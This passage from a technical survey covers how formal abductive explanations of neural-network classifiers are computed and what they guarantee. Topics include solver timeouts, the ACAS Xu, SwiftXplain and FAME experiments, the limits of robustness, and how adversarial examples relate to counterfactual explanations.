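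The saving grows with the number of features. If only one of 1,024 features matters, QuickXplain needs between 11 and 21 queries, depending on that feature's position in the order. But if all $m$ features matter, it needs $2m - 1$ queries, almost twice as many as the deletion algorithm.

### Unanswered queries and wrong answers

Both algorithms assume that every query gets a correct answer. In practice, a solver may time out and a fast attack may miss an adversarial example, and these two failures have very different consequences.

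When the solver times out, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature, as if the solver had found an adversarial example. The final set is still sufficient, because the algorithm frees a feature only with a proof, but the set may contain unnecessary features.

An incomplete attack fails in the other direction. If it misses an adversarial example and the algorithm takes its silence for a proof, a feature that had to stay fixed goes free. Here is the run at $\epsilon = 1$ again, with different things going wrong:

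| What goes wrong | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | keep | free | free | {1}, an $\epsilon$-AXp |
| timeout on feature 2 | keep | keep | free | {1,2}, sufficient but not minimal |
| attack fails on feature 1 only | free | keep | keep | {2,3}, not sufficient |
| attack fails every time | free | free | free | empty set, not sufficient |

The guarantee in the third row is false because $(0.49, 1, 1)$ agrees with the instance on features 2 and 3 but gets class 0. The last row is worse, because an empty explanation means that the classifier is locally robust, and this one isn't.

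The third run produces evidence of its mistake. When the algorithm tests feature 2, the attack may return $(0.49, 1, 1)$, which differs from the instance only in feature 1. In a correct run, an adversarial example found while testing a feature must differ from the instance in that feature, because the set was sufficient while the feature was fixed. A program could check for this with very little computation, though the check would catch only some of the errors.

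A complete query on the final set would catch all of these errors. If it proves that no adversarial example remains, the set is a true $\epsilon$-AXp, since the attack found a real adversarial example for every feature it kept. This one proof replaces many, but it is the hardest in the run because the final set leaves the most features free.

Timeouts also mean that a non-empty explanation no longer proves that an adversarial example exists. If every feature in the explanation is there because of a timeout, the classifier may be locally robust.

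### Collision-avoidance networks

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the deletion algorithm on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and chooses one of five manoeuvres. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, about 15 times the earlier limit for formal explanations. They used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, as the robustness tool and limited each query to 80 minutes.

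They picked three random points for each network and computed two explanations per point, one at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and one at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each network has five inputs, so each explanation took five queries. Their results for the individual runs add up as follows.

| Outcome of the 135 runs at each distance | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Empty explanation, so locally robust | 63 | 30 |
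| At least one adversarial example found | 67 | 89 |
| Neither: every feature kept was a timeout | 5 | 16 |
| Runs with at least one timeout | 6 | 29 |

The third row contains the cases in which a non-empty explanation does not show whether the classifier is robust. One of the 16 cases at 0.1 can still be resolved, because the run at 0.05 found an adversarial example for the same point.

One result must be an error. For the first point on one network, the explanation is empty at distance 0.1 but has two features at 0.05, and neither run timed out. An empty explanation means there is no adversarial example within 0.1, so there can't be one within 0.05, and the explanation there should be empty too. In seven other runs the explanation was also longer at the smaller distance, but those results are possible because each run returns only one of the explanations at its distance.

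Computing an explanation took anywhere from under two seconds to almost five hours. Runs that freed many features tended to be slow, because each freed feature enlarges the region the solver must search. Large explanations were often quick to compute, since finding an adversarial example is usually easier than proving that none exists.

The experiment showed that the method could handle a network with 300 units, but the network had only five inputs. The points were also random combinations of input values rather than recorded encounters between aircraft, so the proportion of robust points doesn't apply to real flights.

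### Images and parallel queries

The deletion algorithm needs 784 queries for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and each may be slow. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), VeriX and its successor VeriX+ could guarantee minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. For larger networks, the explanations were sufficient but could contain unnecessary pixels.

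In a 2024 paper at the KR conference on knowledge representation, Izza and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries. They began with dichotomic search, which lists the features and uses binary search to find the shortest initial stretch that is sufficient. The last feature of that stretch is needed, and every feature after it can be left free to vary. The algorithm then repeats the search with the needed feature fixed. Finding each needed feature takes about $\log_2 m$ queries, where $m$ is the number of features, so the method saves queries only when explanations are short. On a traffic-sign network whose explanations had 448 of 1,024 features, dichotomic search made 3,088 queries, while deletion made 1,024.

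Their algorithm, SwiftXplain, runs many queries at the same time. It cuts the list of features into as many pieces as there are processors and tests all the cut points together, rather than testing one midpoint. When few features remain, it switches to testing each one separately, in parallel. If freeing each of 60 features separately produces an adversarial example, all 60 are needed and the algorithm can fix them at once.

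Features that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. In the three-feature classifier, freeing either feature 1 or feature 2 alone permits no adversarial example within $l_\infty$ distance 0.45, but freeing both permits one. SwiftXplain therefore frees only one feature when several parallel tests each show that a feature can be freed.

The experiments used MNIST digits and photographs of German road signs (GTSRB), with 25 images per network. The verifier, MN-BaB, is complete, so the explanations are minimal if every query finishes.

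| Network | $\epsilon$ | Features in explanation | Deletion | SwiftXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, dense | 0.02 | 447 of 1,024 | 63 s | 12 s |
| Road signs, small convolutional | 0.003 | 313 of 1,024 | 65 s | 16 s |
| Road signs, convolutional | 0.003 | 174 of 1,024 | over 4 hours | 74 min |
| Digits, small dense | 0.025 | 180 of 784 | 220 s | 85 s |
| Digits, dense | 0.08 | 229 of 784 | 151 s | 137 s |
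| Digits, small convolutional | 0.08 | 116 of 784 | over 4 hours | 86 min |

SwiftXplain had 60 processor cores and the deletion algorithm had two, so a speed-up of one to five times is modest. Its main advantage is in the two rows where deletion produced nothing within four hours. Queries on those networks took more than a minute and a half on average, so running hundreds of them in sequence would have exceeded the limit.

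### Leaving the doubtful features free

De Palma and colleagues (December 2025) worked with much larger networks, on which most queries time out. The usual rule is to keep a feature fixed when its query times out, which shrinks the region that later queries search. The region stays too small for the solver to find an adversarial example, but is still too large for it to prove that none exists.

Their alternative sorts the features into three groups. A feature is an "invariant" if the verifier proves that it can be left free, a "counterfactual" if the verifier finds an adversarial example, and an "unknown" if the verifier times out. Unknown features stay free in later queries, so the search region keeps growing and adversarial examples become easier to find. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. They call it "verifier-optimal" because it depends on what the particular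 verifier can prove.

They illustrate the idea with a small network for breast-cancer data, which has nine features. Under both rules, the verifier frees features 1 to 5 and finds an adversarial example for feature 6.

| Feature | Timed-out features stay fixed | Timed-out features stay free |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | timeout | timeout |
| 8 | proved free | adversarial example |
| 9 | timeout | adversarial example |
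| Explanation | {6,7,9} | {6,7,8,9} |

De Palma and colleagues describe the counterfactuals 6, 8 and 9 as more important to the decision than the unknown feature 7. This ranks feature 8, the only one known to be unnecessary, above feature 7, which may well be needed. The run in the first column proved that $\{6,7,9\}$ is sufficient without feature 8. In the second run, the adversarial example for feature 8 depends on feature 7 changing too, but the final explanation holds feature 7 fixed.

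The example also conflicts with the paper's own definition, under which the verifier must be unable to prove a feature of the explanation free when only that feature and the invariants vary. Here the verifier can prove feature 8 free in this way. The paper's theorem that the algorithm always returns a verifier-optimal explanation therefore can't be right as stated, although the returned set is always sufficient.

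The main experiments used two convolutional networks, one with about 25,000 ReLU units and one with about 230,000. The data were MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each query had a 60-second limit. The averages cover ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger.

| Units and data | $\epsilon$ | Standard rule | New rule | Counterfactuals (new rule) |
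|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, digits | 0.25 | 248 features, 45 min | 255 features, 10 min | 160 |
| 25,000, photographs | 8/255 | 461 features, 2.5 hours | 462 features, 19 min | 210 |
| 230,000, digits | 0.25 | 452 features, 4 hours | 457 features, 74 min | 207 |
| 230,000, photographs | 16/255 | 731 features, 7.1 hours | 733 features, 1.8 hours | 467 |

Under the standard rule, the verifier found no adversarial examples on these networks. Every feature in those explanations was included because the verifier timed out on it, so after seven hours of computation it was still unknown whether any feature was needed or whether the network was locally robust. The new rule settles the question of local robustness, since its adversarial examples are real, but not whether any feature is needed. The counterfactual pixels may still help someone understand the decision. In one digit image, they trace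 a change that would turn the digit into another.

De Palma and colleagues also sped up the computation with a program called FaVeX. Consecutive queries usually differ by one feature, so FaVeX reuses the verifier's division of the previous problem. It also starts each attack from the input that came closest to succeeding in the previous attack, and varies only the newly freed feature. For standard explanations on networks of 20 and 100 units, the full program was up to 13 and 16 times faster, respectively, than earlier strategies running on the same verifier.

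### Freeing many features with one bound

In FAME, published in March 2026, Boumazouza and colleagues avoid testing most features individually. They enclose the network's output between linear functions of the input. For each rival class, this gives an upper bound on how far that class's score can exceed the predicted class's score anywhere in the region. If the bound is at most zero for every rival, no input in the region changes the prediction.

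Because the bound is linear, each feature contributes to it separately. Suppose there is one rival, the bound is $-2$ when nothing changes, and freeing four features can raise it by at most 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. Freeing the first two together raises it to at most $-0.8$, so both can be freed. Adding the third could raise it above zero, to 0.2, and the proof would fail. Because the sum covers the features' combined effect, FAME can free a whole batch at once, which separate tests can't justify.

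With two classes, it is easy to choose the largest possible batch by sorting the features by contribution and freeing them until the total gets too high. With more classes, a batch has to satisfy one such limit for each rival class, which makes the choice an NP-hard form of the knapsack problem. FAME uses a greedy rule that picks the feature using up the least of any limit. In a single round, this rule produced explanations that were on average at most nine features longer than those from the exact method, in about a tenth of the time.

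The bounds are loose when every feature may change at once, so FAME computes them for a region where only a limited number of features can vary besides those already free. After freeing a batch of features, it recalculates the bounds and repeats this until it can't free any more. It then tests the remaining features individually with the same bounds.

The result is sufficient, but it is minimal only in the sense that these bounds can't justify freeing another feature. A final run of VeriX+ with Marabou can remove what the bounds missed. Boumazouza and colleagues compared both versions with VeriX+ alone, at $\epsilon = 0.05$ for digits and 0.01 for road signs:

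| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Road signs, dense | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

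The final run removed fewer than nine features on average for every network, so the approximate bounds had left few unnecessary features in the explanations for these examples. FAME can produce shorter explanations than VeriX+, even though VeriX+ is designed to find exactly minimal ones, because the two methods free features in different orders and arrive at different explanations.

The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but this isn't true for the dense road-sign network. That network's explanations also averaged 243 features after one round and 333 after all the rounds, which is odd because later rounds are only supposed to free more features and so shrink the explanations.

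### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ is NP-hard. Once a solver has fixed which units pass their input on and which output zero, the network is a linear function and the question is easy. But 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Solvers use bounds to rule out most combinations in large groups, and they run out of time when the bounds are too loose.

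Computing an $\epsilon$-AXp is at least as hard as answering one robustness query, because the explanation is empty exactly when the classifier is locally robust. The deletion algorithm computes an explanation with at most $m$ such queries, so faster robustness tools also make explanations faster to compute.

For some classifiers both problems are easy. Boumazouza and colleagues contrast neural networks and random forests, for which finding an explanation is hard, with simpler models that have efficient algorithms. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, each free feature lowers the predicted class's score the most at one end of its range, and the sign of its weight determines which end. Checking whether an adversarial example exists then only requires setting each free feature to that end and adding up the weighted values.

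Finding a shortest explanation is harder than finding a minimal one. The task is to decide whether there is a set of at most $k$ features such that every nearby input that agrees with the instance on those features gets the same class. Even checking a proposed set is hard, because it takes a robustness query. Problems of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most researchers believe contains harder problems than NP. None of the systems above guarantees a shortest explanation.

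### The largest networks so far

De Palma and colleagues used the largest network in these experiments, which has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million parameters. FAME has also produced explanations for ResNet-2B, a small network of the same general type as ResNet-50, which researchers use to benchmark verifiers.

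The explanations for the 230,000-unit network are sufficient but not known to be minimal, and on the digits they fix more than half of the pixels. The network was also trained specifically to make robustness proofs easier, so more queries would probably go unanswered on an ordinary network of the same size. When Huang and Marques-Silva's solver answered all five queries for a collision-avoidance network, the explanation was minimal, but that network had only 300 units.

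## Which inputs the guarantee covers, and when a changed prediction is an error

The guarantee of a sufficient set can cover inputs that are impossible in practice. Its proof also doesn't use the correct class of any input, so it can show that a prediction won't change, but not whether a change would be an error.

### No useful classifier is robust everywhere

An empty $\epsilon$-AXp shows that a classifier is locally robust at one input. One might hope to prove the same for all inputs at once. A classifier is globally robust for $\epsilon$ if

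$$\forall v, x \in \mathbb{F}: \ \lVert x - v \rVert_p \le \epsilon \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

In December 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva argued in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that no classifier with real-valued features has this property for any $\epsilon > 0$, unless it gives every input the same class.

Their proof starts with two inputs $a$ and $b$ that get different classes. Suppose we walk in a straight line from $a$ to $b$ in steps no longer than $\epsilon$. At least one step must change the class. The inputs at the two ends of that step are within $\epsilon$ of each other and get different classes, so the classifier is not globally robust.

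The paper also makes the stronger claim that a single input can have adversarial examples at every distance. Let $z$ be the furthest point on the line such that every point before it has the same class as $a$. Every region around $z$, however small, contains an input with $a$'s class and an input without it. At least one of these must differ in class from $z$, so the $\epsilon$-AXp at $z$ is non-empty for every $\epsilon$.

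Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a classifier that has one feature. They trained it on five inputs with a standard toolkit. It predicts class 1 when $0.93198992\,x - 0.64735516 \ge 0$, so the boundary between the classes is at about $x = 0.6946$.

| Training input | Class | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.6946 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 |
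| 1.0 | 1 | 0.3054 |

The classifier gets all five right and would pass a local robustness test with $\epsilon = 0.005$ at each of them. But it is not robust at the boundary for any $\epsilon$, and with $\epsilon = 0.005$ it fails the test everywhere between about 0.6896 and 0.6996.

The argument also holds for discrete features, provided that $\epsilon$ is large enough to let one feature change, because $a$ can be turned into $b$ one feature at a time. Izza and Marques-Silva confirmed this on 13 binarised neural networks that classify images, a type of network that solvers handle well. They gave a solver two copies of each network and asked for two inputs that differ in a single pixel value but get different classes. The solver found such a pair for every network, taking between a quarter of a second and 158 seconds. The theorem guaranteed that the pairs existed, so the experiment mainly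 shows how quickly a solver can find one. The solver could choose both inputs, and neither had to look like a digit or a photograph.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much broader conclusion from this, that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". They call the continuing work on local robustness misguided. That work includes VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which tools check whether a network is robust around each of a set of inputs from standard datasets.

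This doesn't follow, because local robustness is, by their own definition, a property of a classifier at a particular input. At 0.7 with $\epsilon = 0.005$, the claim is that every input from 0.695 to 0.705 gets class 1, which is true because they all lie above the boundary. The input 0.6946 is outside that range, so what happens there can't refute the proof. The same goes for the guarantee of an $\epsilon$-AXp.

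Their objection does show that robustness at every tested input does not imply robustness in general. If a network passes on 95 of 100 test images, it has been proven robust only in the neighbourhoods of those 95 images, and the next image may lie in none of them.

Izza and Marques-Silva's case against certification is weaker. They take their definition from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who call a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within some set around that input. Izza and Marques-Silva formalise this with a single $\epsilon$ for all inputs, which makes the definition impossible to satisfy. If the size of the neighbourhood can vary with the input, their one-feature classifier has a guarantee at every input except the boundary point.

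Another response is to let the classifier abstain near a boundary, as Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed. If the one-feature classifier abstained within 0.005 of 0.6946, inputs in classes 0 and 1 would be at least 0.01 apart. The theorem still applies if we count "abstain" as a class, but a small change could turn a decision only into an abstention, which a person could review.

A decision boundary is correct where the true class changes. For example, if the correct answer depends on whether a measurement exceeds a legal limit, a perfect classifier must change its answer at that limit. Only constant classifiers are globally robust, and they misclassify every input that belongs to another class.

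### Excluding impossible inputs

Both the proof above and the definition of a sufficient set treat every combination of feature values as a possible input. We can drop that assumption by adding a constraint $\xi(x)$ that holds only for inputs that can occur. A set $X$ is then sufficient if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\xi(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

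Ignatiev and colleagues credit Gorji and Rubin (2022) and Cooper and Amgoud (2023) with bringing such constraints into formal explanations, and Yu and colleagues (2023) with using constraints extracted from data.

The three-bit function from the earlier sections, which outputs 1 when ($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$ holds, shows the effect. The instance is $(1,0,0)$, with class 0. The table compares its explanations with no constraint, with the constraint that $x_2 = 1$ only when $x_3 = 1$, and with the constraint that $x_2 = x_3$.

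| Constraint | Possible inputs | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Can one changed feature alter the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | {2,3} | {2} and {3} | yes |
| if $x_2 = 1$, then $x_3 = 1$ | 6 | {3} | {3} | yes |
| $x_2 = x_3$ | 4 | {2} and {3} | {2,3} | no |

In the middle row, the constraint rules out $(1,1,0)$, the input that required fixing feature 2. Fixing feature 3 at 0 now leaves only $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, both in class 0. Like a smaller $\epsilon$, a constraint leaves fewer inputs to cover, so it cannot make the shortest explanation longer. The duality between the two kinds of explanation still holds.

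A guarantee that relies on the constraint fails if the constraint is wrong. If $(1,1,0)$ does occur, $\{3\}$ is not sufficient, because this input agrees with the instance on feature 3 but gets class 1. The longer explanation $\{2,3\}$ is still correct.

The bottom row carries a greater risk. Suppose features 2 and 3 are two sensors measuring the same quantity, so they always agree in normal operation. Under the constraint, the classifier is locally robust when at most one feature can change, and the explanation for that distance is empty. An attacker who tampers with one sensor makes the two disagree. This produces an input that the constraint excludes, $(1,1,0)$ or $(1,0,1)$, and the classifier assigns it class 1. A program could protect the guarantee by rejecting any input in which the sensors disagree, so that every input reaching the classifier satisfies the constraint.

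A constraint extracted from data needs particular care because new inputs may violate it. In the one-feature example, no training input lies between 0.4 and 0.7. If we assumed that no input ever does, the classifier would be globally robust for every $\epsilon$ below 0.3. The theorem wouldn't apply, because its proof assumes that the points on the line between $a$ and $b$ are possible inputs. The certified distance at 0.7 would rise from 0.0054 to almost 0.3. But the constraint is based on five data points, and an input of 0.69 would disprove both the constraint and the guarantee at 0.7.

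Izza and Marques-Silva similarly argue that a probability distribution inferred from training data makes some inputs unlikely but not impossible, and that the training data are a tiny fraction of the feature space.

### Explanations over prototypes

Constraints change which inputs the guarantee covers, but the explanation is still a set of input features. For a photograph, those features are pixels, and a list of several hundred pixels is hard for a person to use. Two recent approaches keep the logic of abductive explanations but replace the pixels with something closer to what people see.

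In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) study networks that classify an image by comparing it with prototypes, which are fragments of training images. An encoder first turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. The network then measures how similar each vector is to each prototype, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and computes each class score as a weighted sum of these similarities. ProtoPNet, the original network of this type, explains its decision by showing the user a fixed number of the best-matching prototypes.

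Such an explanation can fit images from different classes. Soria and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Match in image A | Match in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
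| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image A scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts "royal". If the explanation shows only the top prototype, it describes an image that contains a royal beak with a match of 8 and matches no other prototype better. Image B also fits this description, but it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts "emperor".

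Soria and colleagues add prototypes to the description, strongest match first, until it guarantees the class. Two are enough here. If the royal beak matches at 8, the emperor neck patch at 3 and every other prototype at no more than 3, then "emperor" scores at most 81 and "royal" scores at least 95. The emperor neck patch counts in favour of "emperor", but it belongs in the explanation because its match is low.

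This guarantee extends to raw images. It covers every image whose encoding satisfies the condition, however different its pixels are, because the method checks every combination of matches that the condition allows, and every image produces some combination of matches.

A failed check may not correspond to any image, because the worst combination of matches may be one that no image can produce. The method may therefore add a prototype that isn't needed. Removing any element from the final explanation makes the method's proof fail, but there may be no image that fits the remaining elements and gets another class. So a non-empty explanation over prototypes, unlike a non-empty $\epsilon$-AXp, doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

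The guarantee also doesn't establish local robustness. If a faint change to the pixels lowers the royal-beak match from 8 to 7.9, the image no longer satisfies the condition, so the guarantee no longer covers it. We could relax the condition here, because the classifier still predicts "royal" whenever that match exceeds 6.6 and the other limits hold. But we would still have to prove that no image within $\epsilon$ falls outside those limits, which is a robustness query about the encoder.

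Soria and colleagues computed explanations for networks trained on seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. With the method used in the penguin example, explanations contained an average of 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 24.9 for car photographs, and 239 for bird photographs. From such averages they conclude that nearly all explanations in the original ProtoPNet style are misleading. The averages don't quite support this. For correctly classified cars the average was 12.3, so displaying ten prototypes could have been enough for many of them.

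Wrong predictions needed longer explanations. On the bird photographs, explanations averaged 217 prototypes for correct predictions and 352 for incorrect ones. A second method, which builds explanations from pairs of an image region and a prototype, used an average of 671 pairs for correct predictions on these photographs and all 98,000 possible pairs for incorrect ones. Soria and colleagues suggest that length could serve as a sign of uncertainty. For most datasets, though, the second method ran on only five images per class.

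### Explanations over concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses named concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". The researchers split a vision model into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector called its embedding, and a head, which assigns a class to the embedding. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. The researchers find these directions with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. To erase a concept, they remove its direction from the embedding.

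An abductive explanation is then a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the prediction whichever other concepts are erased. Some correctly classified ships had the explanation $\{\text{harbour}\}$, and some correctly classified deer had $\{\text{forest}\}$. A model that recognises deer by the trees behind them may misclassify a deer in a car park.

The guarantee here covers only the embeddings produced by erasing concepts from a single image's embedding. Changing even one pixel gives the image a new embedding, which the guarantee does not cover. An embedding with some concepts erased may also not correspond to any possible image.

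The guarantee for the single image also depends on an assumption. The models had vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, and 300 concepts can be erased in $2^{300}$ different patterns. To avoid checking them all, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original. They then need only erase every concept outside the proposed explanation and run the head once. They report experimental support for the assumption, but it can fail even in a very simple model.

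Suppose a head adds 1 for "harbour", subtracts 2 for "forest", adds 3 for "sea", and predicts "ship" if the total is positive. An image with all three concepts scores 2. To test $\{\text{harbour}\}$, the method erases the other two. The score is 1, so the set passes. But erasing only "sea" leaves a score of $-1$, and the prediction changes. Under the full definition, $\{\text{sea}\}$ is the only explanation. The shortcut fails because "forest" counts against the predicted class. Such concepts are probably common in real images.

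The results also depend on the erasure procedure, since erasing one concept can alter the strength of others. Canizales and colleagues compared three procedures, one of which could change the embedding even when there was nothing to erase. On the models with a VGG19 encoder, this alone often changed the prediction, so they dropped that procedure for those models.

| Explanation over | What it holds fixed | What varies | Does it cover other images? |
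|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | the values of certain pixels | the other pixels | yes, every image that keeps those values (and is within $\epsilon$, if there is a limit) |
| Prototypes | how well certain prototypes match | everything else in the image | yes, every image with matches that satisfy the condition |
| Concepts | certain concepts in one embedding | which other concepts are erased | no |

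### When the new class is correct

The formal definition of an adversarial example requires only that the predicted class change. If someone redraws an image of a 5 as a proper 6 and the classifier answers "6", the new image is a counterexample to the prediction "5", just as a 5 with a few stray dots would be if the dots changed the prediction. This was already true of the MNIST experiment in 2019, where the solver could extend the strokes of a 5 until the network classified the image as a 6.

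In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Timo Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must also be misclassified. He compares adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations, which present the closest input that gets a different class, often as advice. Both are found by solving the same optimisation problem, which balances closeness to the original input against reaching the desired class. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning, therefore described an adversarial example as a counterfactual by another name. Browne and Swift also considered the two formally equivalent, differing in whether the features mean anything to people.

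Freiesleben's main argument against this is a thought experiment about an image classifier that gives the correct answer for every input that has one. We can still search for the closest input with a different class, and for an image of a 3 we might find a similar-looking 9. That 9 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier is right about it and nobody could use it to fool the system. Since a perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, the two can't be the same.

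The same applies to the formal explanations in the earlier sections. Without a distance limit, even a perfect digit classifier has a non-empty abductive explanation for every image of a 3, because some other image is a real 9. A non-empty explanation is therefore evidence of a fault only if the distance limit $\epsilon$ is small enough to rule out changes that turn the 3 into another digit.

Freiesleben calls an input within $\epsilon$ of the original that gets a different class an "$\epsilon$-alternative", which is almost exactly what the formal papers call an adversarial example. A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance. Whether an input is misclassified depends on its true label, which usually comes from human experts. Some inputs have no true label, either because the experts disagree or because the input is unrealistic, so there is no answer to whether a changed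 prediction on them is an error.

He also sees a smaller difference in how close the changed input has to be to the original. An attack still works if it changes slightly more than necessary, but a counterfactual that changes too much can mislead. Suppose a bank tells a woman that she would have received a loan if she had earned more and been a man, when the higher salary alone would have been enough. Her gender then looks like a reason for the rejection when it wasn't one. Contrastive explanations avoid this problem because a minimal set can't include a feature that didn't need to change.

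His other loan example shows why the true label matters. An applicant learns that she would be accepted with €5,000 more salary a year and one fewer outstanding loan. The classifier would also accept her if she claimed on the form to own two more pets than she does. The extra salary and smaller number of loans would make her a better credit risk, so the new decision may well be right, whereas the false claim would change nothing about her.

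For images, the closest input that the classifier assigns to another class is usually misclassified. Freiesleben attributes this to the size of the input space. The training images occupy a tiny part of it, and images from different classes lie far apart, so a search close to one image will probably find an input unlike any in the training data.

Robustness work uses a small $\epsilon$ on the similar assumption that the true class doesn't change within that distance. If this holds, two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other that get different predictions can't both be classified correctly. But the error may be in the original prediction. If the classifier mistakes a 5 for a 6, an "adversarial example" might be a nearby image that it correctly calls a 5. A proof of local robustness around that 5 would show that the classifier is wrong about every image in the neighbourhood.

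The assumption that an altered image keeps its true class becomes doubtful as $\epsilon$ grows. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the brightness range, De Palma and colleagues found pixels that trace a change from one digit to another. Whether the new prediction is wrong then depends on what a person would see in the altered image. A search for adversarial examples also misses the opposite error, in which the altered image really does show a 6 but the classifier still predicts "5", because the prediction hasn't changed. This error satisfies the guarantee of a sufficient set, which fixes the prediction for every input the set covers, including any whose true class is different.

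### Two kinds of method, nearly the same output

Freiesleben's distinction concerns what the results are. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compares the outputs of the programs used in each field.

Their analysis assumes that the classifier's score is linear near the input, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and that the class changes where the score crosses zero. Wachter and colleagues' method looks for an input that brings the score close to a target $s$, with a penalty $\lambda$ for distance. DeepFool, an attack, looks for the shortest step to the boundary. The changes they make to the input simplify to

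$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}} = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = \frac{-f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

With $s = 0$, DeepFool and the counterfactual method change the input in the same direction, and the lengths of their changes become equal as $\lambda$ approaches zero. For $w = (3,4)$ and an input with score $-5$, DeepFool changes the features by $(0.6, 0.8)$, which brings the score to 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the counterfactual method changes them by about $(0.58, 0.77)$, which brings the score to about $-0.19$, just short of the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for an attack by Carlini and Wagner. They also show that two methods that use a generative model to keep their results realistic solve the same problem if they use the same model and every feature can change.

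They then ran the methods on income, bail and credit data. One measure compared two methods by ranking the features according to how much each method changed them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The ranges below cover two datasets, each with a logistic regression and a neural network.

| Counterfactual method | Attack | Mean rank correlation |
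|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | DeepFool | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| Wachter and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| With generative model | With generative model | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Wachter and colleagues | With generative model | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| With generative model | DeepFool | 0.63 to 0.80 |

Whether a program uses a generative model made more difference than whether its designers meant it to explain or to attack. But part of the similarity between explanation and attack programs comes from the set-up. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including age and race, which a method meant to give people advice would normally leave fixed.

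The comparison also never uses the true label of the changed inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker can tell an attack from an explanation, and whether banks that issue counterfactual explanations are helping people trick the banks' models. They can't answer either question from their measurements, because they compare only the inputs the programs return. To tell the applicant with the higher salary from the one with the invented pets, the bank needs to know which features are relevant to repayment and whether the values on the form are true.

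## Explanations that lack a full guarantee

Most explanations in use are not abductive explanations. Some guarantee the prediction for most inputs instead of all, some are based on sampling, and others only give each feature a score. The link to adversarial examples depends on the requirement that every matching input keep its class, so it is weaker for explanations that don't meet that requirement.

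### Keeping the class for most inputs

A probabilistic abductive explanation requires only that a stated share of inputs keep the class. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, accept a set of features $X$ if

$$\frac{|\{x \in \mathbb{F} : x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X, \text{ and } \kappa(x) = c\}|}{|\{x \in \mathbb{F} : x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\}|} \ge T,$$

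where $T$ is a threshold such as 95%. The set is a probabilistic abductive explanation if no proper subset also reaches $T$. With $T = 1$, this is the ordinary definition.

A high threshold guarantees little about the inputs closest to the instance. The table shows an example in which a classifier has nine yes-or-no features and the instance has all nine equal to 1. It gives the class of all 512 inputs.

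| Features 1 to 8 | Feature 9 is 1 | Feature 9 is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| all 1 | class 1 (the instance) | class 1 (1 input) |
| exactly one 0 | class 0 (8 inputs) | class 0 (8 inputs) |
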